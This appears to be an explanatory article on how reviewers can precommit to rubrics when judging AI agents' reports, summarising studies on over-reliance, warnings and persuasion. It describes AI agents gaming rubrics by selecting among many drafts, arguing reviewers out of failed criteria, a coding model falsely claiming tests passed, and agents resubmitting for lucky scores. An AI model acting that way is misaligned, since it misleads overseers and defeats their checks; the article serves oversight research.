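The AI improves, because it makes fewer errors and reviewers miss fewer errors in total. But reviewers become half as likely to catch any remaining error, even though they are as careful as before. If they judge the quality of the reports by the errors they find, they will become too confident. The number they find drops from 50 to 8 after two rounds, which looks like an 84% improvement, but the actual number of errors has fallen by only 66%.

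In the example, training only removes errors, which is optimistic. If a subtle error makes a report more appealing, as an invented statistic might, training could make that error more common, and the number of missed errors could rise.

Fixed criteria help prevent undeserved approval only if they cover errors that reviewers would otherwise overlook. For example, asking whether two filters processed the same transactions might make a subtle error obvious. But if developers then train the AI on that question, the remaining errors will be ones that no question covers. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about tasks where people don't know what to ask.

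### Published, hidden and later-revealed criteria

The reviewer could keep some criteria secret so that the AI can't optimise towards them. Suppose a bad draft has a 5% chance of meeting the published criteria and, independently, a 20% chance of meeting one further criterion. The AI writes several drafts and submits the one that does best on the criteria it can see. The table shows how often it gets a bad report accepted.

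| Drafts | All criteria published | One criterion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 500 | 99% | 20% |

If every criterion is published, an agent that writes enough drafts will find one that passes the rubric without deserving to. Keeping one criterion hidden limits the agent's chance of passing to 20%, however many drafts it writes, because it can't select for a quality it doesn't know about. The limit would be higher if the hidden criterion overlapped with the published ones, since a draft chosen to meet those would also be more likely to meet the hidden one.

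Keeping criteria secret can also make the reviewer reject good work. If the agent doesn't know that the comparison must cover three months, it may do a competent analysis of only two. The reviewer has to disclose requirements like this, because nobody could be expected to guess them. A criterion should be hidden only if any sound report would meet it anyway, for example, that the summary's figures match the data.

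A reviewer who explains rejections soon reveals the hidden criteria. An agent told "you ignored seasonal changes" knows that criterion next time. Even an unexplained rejection is informative if the agent can resubmit. An agent that may submit all 100 drafts until one passes again has a 63% chance of approval. Secrecy also protects less when the criteria are conventional, because a model trained on many people's approval may already have learned what reviewers usually want.

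A secret rubric creates a different problem for precommitment, because the reviewer can change it after reading the report without anyone knowing. To make such a change detectable, the reviewer can publish a hash of the rubric before the agent starts and the rubric itself after giving the verdict. Anyone can then hash the published rubric and check that the two hashes match. A short rubric should include some random characters, or the agent could try likely wordings until one produced the same hash. The reviewer needs new criteria for the next report, since the old ones are no longer secret.

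The reviewer can avoid some of these difficulties by publishing the criteria and hiding only which parts of the report they will check. For example, the rule might be that every figure must match the data, and the reviewer might check ten figures chosen at random after the report arrives. If 10% of the figures are wrong, the check will find at least one mistake about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and checking 20 figures raises that to 88%. Because the agent doesn't know which figures will be checked, it can prepare only by getting more of them right.

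Random checks work for figures because the reviewer can compute the correct value of each one. They don't help the reviewer decide whether a laboratory test is relevant to real use, because the reviewer has no independent answer to compare with the AI's argument, whether or not the criteria are secret.

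## Which defences have been tested on people who review AI output?

Researchers have tested several defences on people who judge AI output, but apparently not precommitment. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to write criteria before or after seeing an AI's output and then counted how many bad outputs they accepted. In the closest experiments, people committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's, with mixed results. Warnings have made people harder to persuade, but most of the experiments can't show whether people got better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

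Committing to an answer is different from committing to criteria. A doctor who has written down a diagnosis can compare it directly with the AI's, but the reviewer at the payments company hasn't written their own report on the fraud filter and can only say in advance what a good one should contain. The hiring experiment is closer to the reviewer's situation because its evaluators committed to criteria first, but it involved no AI.

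### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think or answer for themselves before they can rely on AI advice, much as doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the starting point for much of the later work, compared three forcing designs with two simple ways of explaining the AI's advice in a study of 199 people. People followed wrong advice significantly less often with the forcing designs than with the explanations.

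People gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. A company that let its reviewers choose how to work might therefore end up with the least protective methods. The designs helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning that they like effortful thinking.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Teaching people to make themselves stop and think has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common errors and how to counter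 them made fewer mistakes on written cases. But in another study, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

Even people who have committed to an answer can abandon it for a worse one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their minds. Afterwards they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much answering first helped, but it clearly wasn't enough on its own to prevent these switches.

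Srinivasan and Thomason then tested making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision, whenever their trust rose above 8. On the science questions, this reduced switches to wrong answers. In a separate test, the AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong, which reduced such switches by 10–23% when trust was high.

Showing counter-arguments every time helped less than showing them only when trust was high. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely. Reviewers could also start to skim a standard caution at the top of every AI report. Showing the caution only when trust is high is difficult in practice, because the experiment relied on people rating their trust after every problem, and attempts to infer trust from behaviour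 weren't accurate enough.

### Questioning the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a test of precommitment. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and its draft. The researchers had planted a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps in three of the five plans, and these errors carried over into the drafts.

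Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked against the planted errors.

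According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who did it missed the fewest errors, but only the what-if group, which missed the most, did significantly worse. None of the exercises was clearly better than no exercise. Each group made only 135 to 180 judgements of flawed work, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

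A further analysis, which adjusts for people's traits and for differences between tasks, reverses two of the raw results. After adjustment, the assumptions group is significantly less accurate than the group with no exercise, although the assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures. Flawed drafts also become easier to judge than sound ones. The analysis may have counted mistakes as successes. If so, it is evidence that the exercise helped.

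People did the exercises after they had read the draft and formed an opinion, so the study tested whether the exercises made them reconsider, not whether committing to criteria beforehand would help. People found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, which is another reason not to rely on reviewers' own opinions of a defence.

### Keeping the AI's conclusion out of sight

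Forensic scientists have a procedure called linear sequential unmasking for recording a judgement before they see information that could bias it. A DNA analyst, for example, examines the sample from the crime scene and records which features they can read reliably before looking at the suspect's sample. They have to document any later change to their reading. An analyst who already knew the suspect's profile might see it in an ambiguous trace.

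Sequential unmasking protects the scoring itself, which fixed criteria leave open to persuasion. The payments reviewer would read the data and the method first, record a score for evidence, and only then read the recommendation and the closing section. However, the procedure was designed for forensic samples, so its value for AI review is an inference.

Some experiments have varied how much of the AI's answer people see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some people answered alone, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations.

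| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer was right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The second difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. The suggestions gave little help on those questions, but they did not make people less accurate, because most people got the questions wrong even without them.

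People who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. The 61% figure is more relevant to ordinary review, because a reviewer can send back a bad report without being able to write a good one.

In another version, the AI split each question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one. Xu and colleagues report no sign of over-reliance, which they attribute to people not seeing the model's answers. But they also describe an interface that showed the AI's proposed answers. Accuracy did not clearly change on either type of question, so this version may have avoided over-reliance only because it had little effect.

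The version that split up the question got all 17 test items wrong that asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The AI had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked about the assistant's behaviour. A reviewer who lets an AI draft the checklist for its own report could end up with one that leaves out the most important question in the same way.

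The strongest evidence for hiding a conclusion comes from a larger experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI flagged what it had detected without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. The fraud report could similarly describe how each filter performed without naming the one to launch. The benefit depends on the reviewer's own judgement being sound, as it was in this experiment.

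Withholding parts of the AI's explanation is less promising. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with suggestions from an AI. Partial explanations, which left gaps for people to fill in, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check a path or a spelling for themselves, so full explanations probably made mistakes easier to find.

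### Warnings and training

A warning takes little effort and can noticeably reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some people that language models can sound confident, that developers or users can prompt the models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then discussed a political topic with an AI meant to change their view.

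In the first experiment, 1,992 people talked to GPT-4.1 about housing policy. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 topics. The same warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. A longer warning that also disclosed which side the AI would take reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not clearly better than the shorter warning.

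Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's position across the two experiments, though this average is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). Orchinik and Rand report that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, pooling the percentage reductions across topics and styles of argument. The pooled reduction in points was 2.1, about a quarter of 8.4. The two figures differ because the AI was much more persuasive on some topics than on others. On either measure, roughly half or more of the movement remained.

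Everyone in these experiments had also recorded their view before the conversation, and many changed it anyway, so writing down a position doesn't fully protect people from being persuaded to abandon it. The experiments didn't test whether commitment helps, because there was no comparison group that skipped this step and nobody had promised to stick to their answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appeared during a conversation. Their software monitored a chatbot for manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand, while 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with warnings at the moment of manipulation. When the software also required a written response to each warning, people followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure. Briefing people beforehand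 made no significant difference, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

The people who saw these warnings were more resistant to manipulation but no more likely to notice it. Participants in all groups could flag messages that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged one correctly. So if a reviewer doesn't recall any manipulation, that is weak evidence that the AI had no influence.

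Training aims for a more lasting effect. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026, *Train Yourself as an LLM*) designed a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. They predict words, imitate example answers and choose the responses that score highest. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to charity, one tried to get money without giving a particular reason, and one recommended hotels.

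The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If 40% of people would otherwise have given in, about 28% would do so after the game. The result only just reached statistical significance, and participants knew they wouldn't really lose any money. It is also unclear why the game worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who resisted.

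### Better judgement or more refusals?

A defence can halve the rate at which reviewers accept bad outputs without making them better at telling good outputs from bad ones. For example, reviewers might accept 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones without a warning, but 65% and 15% with one. Sensitivity (*d′*) hardly changes, from 1.37 to 1.42, while the response criterion (*c*) rises from −0.16 to 0.33, so reviewers have mainly become stricter. That is worthwhile if a bad launch does much more harm than a delay, but reviewers could get a similar result by raising the pass mark.

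To tell the two apart, an experiment has to measure what happens to good outputs or honest requests as well.

| Defence | Did people also treat good outputs or honest requests better? |
|---|---|
| Pause when trust is high (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Probably: wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers fell in total |
| Counter-arguments when trust is high (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Probably: the same total fell by 19–36% |
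| Assumptions exercise (Ghosh and colleagues) | Unclear: this group also made the fewest needless objections, but the difference could be chance |
| Warning before a conversation (Orchinik and Rand) | Not measured |
| Warnings during a conversation (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Training game (Fan and colleagues) | Apparently not: people also gave in less often to the charity and the hotel assistant |

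The best evidence of improved judgement comes from Srinivasan and Thomason, but their participants saw the right answer after every problem, so they could learn when to trust the AI. The payments reviewer may not find out for months whether a filter works, and will never know how a rejected filter would have performed.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their game builds general resistance. They also note that, among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking. This hints at some discernment, but the comparison includes only people who agreed to pay, and the game had already affected who agreed.

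Precommitment could make reviewers' judgements better or worse. A rule that requires three months of data makes it harder to excuse a weak report, but it also rules out a sound report based on two months. A trial that counted only bad outputs would make any strict rule look good.

### The missing trial

Researchers could test precommitment by adapting Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, which already includes planted errors and sound drafts for comparison. They would mainly need to change the exercise and when reviewers do it. They would randomly assign each reviewer to write the criteria, weights and pass mark either after reading only the task or after reading the AI's output as well. Both groups would have the same amount of time and would have to apply what they wrote. Researchers would also randomize whether each output comes with the AI's argument for accepting it.

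Each task would need its own criteria. Otherwise, reviewers who wrote criteria after seeing the first output would already have them before seeing the second, and the two groups would no longer differ.

The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the effect. For a comparison of two false acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

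The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 30% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225, or about 120 judgements of bad outputs in each group. A fall from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 per group.

These figures assume independent judgements, but a reviewer who is lenient on one output is likely to be lenient on others. If each reviewer judges *m* bad outputs and the correlation between one reviewer's verdicts is *ρ*, the number of judgements must increase by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With eight bad outputs per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs about 204 judgements, or 26 reviewers. Together, the reviewers should also judge many different outputs, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual ones.

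Showing that precommitment protects people from the AI's argument in particular would require a larger trial. Suppose the false acceptance rate is 15% when reviewers commit first and see the argument, and 30% in the other three conditions. Detecting that pattern would require about 265 independent judgements in each condition, or 1,060 in total, compared with 240 for the simple comparison.

Researchers could learn more by planting two types of fault in the AI outputs, obvious ones that a reviewer would have to excuse and subtle ones that a reviewer could miss. If precommitment works by keeping reviewers' standards from shifting, it should mainly reduce acceptance of outputs with obvious faults. Paying some reviewers a bonus for each output they accept would give them a reason to want it to pass, which almost none of the existing experiments did. Another group could use criteria that someone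 else had written in advance, to separate the benefit of having criteria from the benefit of writing them. Dietitians and teachers wrote different criteria once they had seen AI answers, so researchers should also keep everyone's criteria. They could then check whether the criteria written before or after seeing the outputs better predict real quality.

The simple version would be cheap, at roughly £4,200 for 52 reviewers who each judge eight good and eight bad outputs. This assumes 20 minutes per output, or about 277 hours in total, at the £15 an hour that Xu and colleagues paid. Reviewers with professional expertise would cost several times as much.

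## How should a reviewer set up and keep such a commitment?

A reviewer should finish the rubric before opening the AI's output, leave a copy with a colleague, and make the criteria harder to loosen than to tighten. The table breaks this into eight steps and labels the support for each. "Tested" means researchers have tried the step on people or AI judges scoring outputs. "Analogy" means the support comes from another field, and "reasoned" means there is only an argument for the step. Nobody appears to have tested all eight steps together.

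| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Write criteria from the task alone | Tested, mostly on AI judges |
| 2. Try them on pilot outputs and add what these teach | Analogy with model training |
| 3. Set the weights, the pass mark, any single failure that means rejection, and rules for conflicts | Reasoned |
| 4. Freeze the rubric | Analogy with preregistration |
| 5. Score the output before reading the AI's argument for it | Analogy with forensic science |
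| 6. Score one criterion at a time and cite a passage for each score | Tested on AI judges |
| 7. Calculate the verdict from the scores | Analogy with hiring |
| 8. Restrict later changes to the rubric | Reasoned |

Suppose a software company's coding model sometimes tells users that their code has passed its tests when the model never ran them. An AI agent retrains the model and reports that these false claims have fallen from 12% of tasks to 1%. A reviewer has to decide whether the company should release the retrained model.

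People already find such work hard to judge. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* describes three cases from Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team gives safety research to groups of four to six Claude agents. Each run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions. In one case, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The team then questioned copies of the agents partway through the run and found that one had made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, trying to get a high score by luck. In another, the researcher dismissed a whole run that contained some real work.

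### Writing the rubric

Before reading the report, the reviewer asks what would have to be true for the company to release the model, and writes four criteria. Somebody who knows how coding models fail should write them. Szymanski and colleagues found that language models mostly proposed procedural checks tied to the immediate request, so a model is probably better at filling gaps in a list than at starting one.

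Next, the reviewer tries the criteria on pilot outputs, in this case old reports about other faults. The reviewer finds that one report presented the best of ten training runs as if it were the only one, and so adds a fifth criterion, that the result must hold in a second run.

| Criterion | What earns full marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The agent measured false claims on at least 500 tasks that it hadn't used for training | 30% |
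| Side effects | The share of tasks completed fell by no more than 1 percentage point | 25% |
| Fair comparison | The old and new models did the same tasks with the same settings | 20% |
| Independent count | The agent counted false claims from logs of what the model ran, not from the model's own account | 15% |
| Repeatability | A second training run gave a similar result | 10% |

Each criterion scores 0, 1 or 2, and the pass mark is 80% of the available points. The pilot reports can also serve as examples of each score. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a venture capital firm that compares founders with named founders it already knows. These comparisons replaced descriptions such as "strong", which people had read as praise or doubt depending on what they already thought of the company.

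With a weighted total, a report can pass despite a fatal fault if it scores well elsewhere. If the pass mark were 80% and "the summary matches the logs" were worth 10%, a report with invented figures could score 90% and pass. The reviewer therefore adds a separate rule to reject any report with a figure that contradicts the logs. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends checking such rules first. This also saves time, because the reviewer doesn't have to score a report that is bound to fail.

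The reviewer also has to decide in advance how to score conflicts between criteria. The retrained model might make fewer false claims only because it attempts fewer tasks, so the rubric gives a score of 1 if completed tasks fall by 1 to 3 percentage points and 0 if they fall further. Missing evidence also scores 0, and a reviewer who can't choose between two scores gives the lower one.

### Freezing the rubric

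The simplest way to freeze the rubric is to email it to a colleague, which also time-stamps it. If the agent might read the email, the reviewer can send only a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and release the rubric after the verdict.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the reviewer wrote the rubric before reading the report. A reviewer could also record hashes of five different rubrics and later reveal only the one that gives the verdict they want. The colleague can prevent both problems by keeping the report until the reviewer submits a single rubric or hash.

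Freezing the criteria may also make scoring more consistent. When Hong and colleagues had an AI judge interpret the original rubric afresh instead of using a locked checklist, its agreement with human scorers fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four tasks, though chance could perhaps explain the fall on any one task. They add that locking a vague or incomplete rubric doesn't fix it.

### Scoring before reading the argument

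Before the reviewer sees the report, the colleague splits it into two parts. The first contains the method, results and logs, and the second contains the summary, the discussion and any other argument for accepting the fix. The reviewer scores the first part, one criterion at a time, and cites a passage or log entry for each score.

A reviewer who just resolves to ignore the argument is unlikely to succeed. In *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in the justice system, Dror (2025) calls the belief that people can overcome bias through willpower an illusion and warns that trying to do so can make the bias worse. Dror recommends controlling the order in which people see information, as sequential unmasking does for DNA analysts.

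The reviewer may never need the second part, but it could contain something useful, such as an explanation of an odd result. If the reviewer reads it, they should record any score that changes and why.

A study of fingerprint examiners suggests that some changes are normal. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 170 examiners mark the features they could see in a print of unknown origin before they saw the print they would compare it with. Software recorded every later change. When examiners concluded that the two prints came from the same finger, they had added or removed features 90.3% of the time, and every examiner made some changes.

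Only one of these identifications was wrong, and in that case the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. One case can't establish a rule, but it suggests that an AI review needs a second reviewer if most of the points in the report were added after the first reviewer read the argument. A single added point is unremarkable. The study had no group that worked in the opposite order, so it doesn't show that recording a judgement first makes people more accurate.

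### The verdict and the argument against it

The reviewer finds no figures that contradict the logs. The report does well on most criteria, but the agent never checked whether the retrained model still completes as many tasks, and the second training run worked less well than the first.

| Criterion | Score | Points under the original rubric | Points without the side-effects criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
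| New tasks | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Side effects | 0 | 0 | – |
| Fair comparison | 2 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Independent count | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Repeatability | 1 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Total | | 70 | 93.3 |

The total is 70%, so the report fails. In the discussion, the agent argues that the side-effects criterion shouldn't apply. It retrained the model on only 400 examples, all about reporting test results, and it claims that so little training couldn't have affected anything else. If the reviewer agrees and spreads that criterion's weight across the other four, the total rises to 93.3% and the report passes.

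In general, dropping a criterion with weight *w* and score *s* (as a fraction of full marks) changes the total from *T* to (*T* − *ws*)/(1 − *w*). This raises the total whenever the report scored lower on that criterion than overall, so every report with uneven scores has at least one criterion that an AI would gain by arguing against. Persuading the reviewer to cut the criterion's weight from 25% to 14%, without dropping it, would be enough for the agent.

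The agent may be right about the 400 examples, but the report contains no measurement that could confirm it. The reviewer's best response is to send the report back and ask for that measurement, which would settle the question without changing the rubric.

Calculating the verdict by rule matters because an overall judgement at the end would give the argument another chance to influence the result. Research on hiring and university admissions gives this practice good support. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that combining scores by rule predicted success better than an expert's overall judgement. The abstract, reproduced by Decision Science News, reports an improvement of more than 50% in predicting job performance.

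MIT Sloan Management Review nevertheless advises against giving criteria explicit weights, partly because experienced executives can see how the criteria interact. It also cites interviews that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in 1956. A simple average of six separate scores predicted recruits' performance better than an interviewer's overall impression. An impression formed after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

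As a compromise, reviewers of AI outputs could record an overall impression after scoring and use it only to question a pass, not to overturn a fail. If a report passes but still seems wrong, a second person should look at it, and the reviewer may have found a criterion to add next time.

### Changing the rubric

Some rubrics will be wrong, so reviewers need a way to change them. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that departing from a plan isn't always a problem, because a change can make a test harder to pass, not just easier, and can make its conclusions more valid. The reasons it considers for departing include errors in the plan and unforeseen events. But once reviewers are allowed to change a rubric, nobody can tell from the rubric alone how likely a bad report is to pass. Four rules reduce this problem.

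The reviewer logs every change to the rubric, with the old and new wording, the reason, the time, and whether they had already seen the output. This takes a few minutes. Researchers have often changed their preregistered plans without saying so, and a log makes it harder for a reviewer to do the same with a rubric.

A colleague has to approve any change to the criteria. This takes more work, because the colleague needs to understand the task. They should judge the reason for the change before learning how the change would affect the verdict.

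The reviewer reports both verdicts. The manager in charge of the release would read "70% under the rubric fixed on Monday, 93% without the side-effects criterion" and could see that the decision depended on one untested claim about 400 examples. The manager might then choose whichever verdict they prefer, so the company should decide in advance that the original verdict stands unless the colleague has approved the change.

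Finally, changes that tighten the standard take effect at once, while changes that loosen it have to wait, for example for a day. Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, has similar rules for the limits customers set on their deposits. A customer who wants to raise a limit has to wait 24 hours, but the company must act immediately on a request to lower it.

This last rule causes trouble when a criterion was wrong. Suppose the agent had measured side effects after all, and found that the share of completed tasks fell from 80% to 69%. That scores 0, and the report fails with 70% as before. But suppose the company counts a task as completed whenever the model claims that the tests passed. The 80% then includes the 12% of tasks with false claims, and the 69% includes the remaining 1%. Without them, both models complete 68% of tasks. The drop comes entirely from the model making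 fewer false claims, so any fix that worked would fail this criterion.

With a corrected count, the report earns full marks for side effects and a total of 95%. The correction loosens the standard, so the rule delays it, as it would delay the agent's excuse about the 400 examples. Unlike the excuse, the counting error can be confirmed without seeing the report, because the colleague can look up how the company defines a completed task. The company could let such a correction skip the waiting period.

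The delay is worthwhile only if it stops bad changes often enough. If each wait takes a day and repairing a faulty release takes 30 days, the rule saves time when it prevents more than one bad release for every 30 good corrections it delays. The rule is also designed for a reviewer who is tempted to accept the report. One who dislikes the agent, or whose job it threatens, could keep adding requirements until the report failed. With such a reviewer, tightening the criteria would need approval too.

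### Signs that the procedure is failing

If changes to the rubric nearly always help reports pass, they may be excuses, although an overly strict rubric would produce the same pattern. The company can find out which by checking how the reports it passed turn out. If those that passed only because of a change turn out worse than those that passed under the original rubric, many of the changes were probably excuses.

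Near-identical scores across criteria are another sign, because they suggest the reviewer is scoring an overall impression. One report with full marks on every criterion may just be excellent. The pattern is more worrying if a reviewer's scores vary from report to report but hardly ever within one.

The most direct check is to plant flawed reports among the real ones. A colleague takes a sound report and adds a flaw, such as test tasks the agent had also trained on. The reviewer knows that this happens, but not when. If they accept 4 of 20 planted reports, their estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could have a true rate of up to about 14%, so the company needs to pool results over many months or several reviewers.

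Forensic scientists have a similar technique, the filler-control method, in which an examiner compares the crime-scene sample with several others, including some that can't be the source. If the examiner matches one of those, the match must be an error. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* tested the method with mock fingerprint examiners. It substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects, but it wasn't better overall than the standard procedure.

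Planted reports may also keep reviewers alert. Dror describes a "prevalence effect", in which people are more likely to miss things that are rare. If nearly all of an agent's reports are sound, a reviewer may stop noticing the few that aren't. But colleagues can only plant flaws they think of.

### When the procedure isn't worth its cost

For low-stakes outputs, the procedure can easily take more time than it is worth. Suppose a rubric takes three hours to write and pilot, and applying it adds half an hour to each review. Suppose also that one report in five is bad, and that the rubric cuts the false acceptance rate from 30% to 20%. It then prevents one bad acceptance in every 50 reports. Each mistake prevented takes 175 hours of work if the reviewer writes a new rubric for every report, or 40 hours if they use each rubric for ten reports. The false acceptance rates are invented, since no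 trial has measured them, but the procedure suits recurring decisions better than single ones because reuse spreads the setup time over more reports.

MIT Sloan Management Review describes the extra work as trivial, but its example is a company already investigating an acquisition in depth. A reviewer who would otherwise spend ten minutes on a report will notice the extra work.

Testing an output directly, when possible, is usually a better use of the reviewer's time. Here, the reviewer could give both models 500 new tasks and count the false claims in the logs. This would replace the criteria about new tasks, fair comparison and independent counting, and no argument from the agent could affect the count. The reviewer would still have to decide beforehand how low the rate must be, and check separately for side effects.

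Fixed criteria suit exploratory work poorly because nobody knows in advance what a good result would look like. In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the top score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and eventually produced a correct and useful result. A second run went similarly. The comparison is loose because the score was the agents' target, not a reviewer's standard, but a reviewer who judged the work only by that score would have missed its most valuable part. Reviewers can read exploratory reports without a rubric as long as nobody releases a model based on them. If a report suggests a promising fix, reviewers can write the criteria for a new test of it.
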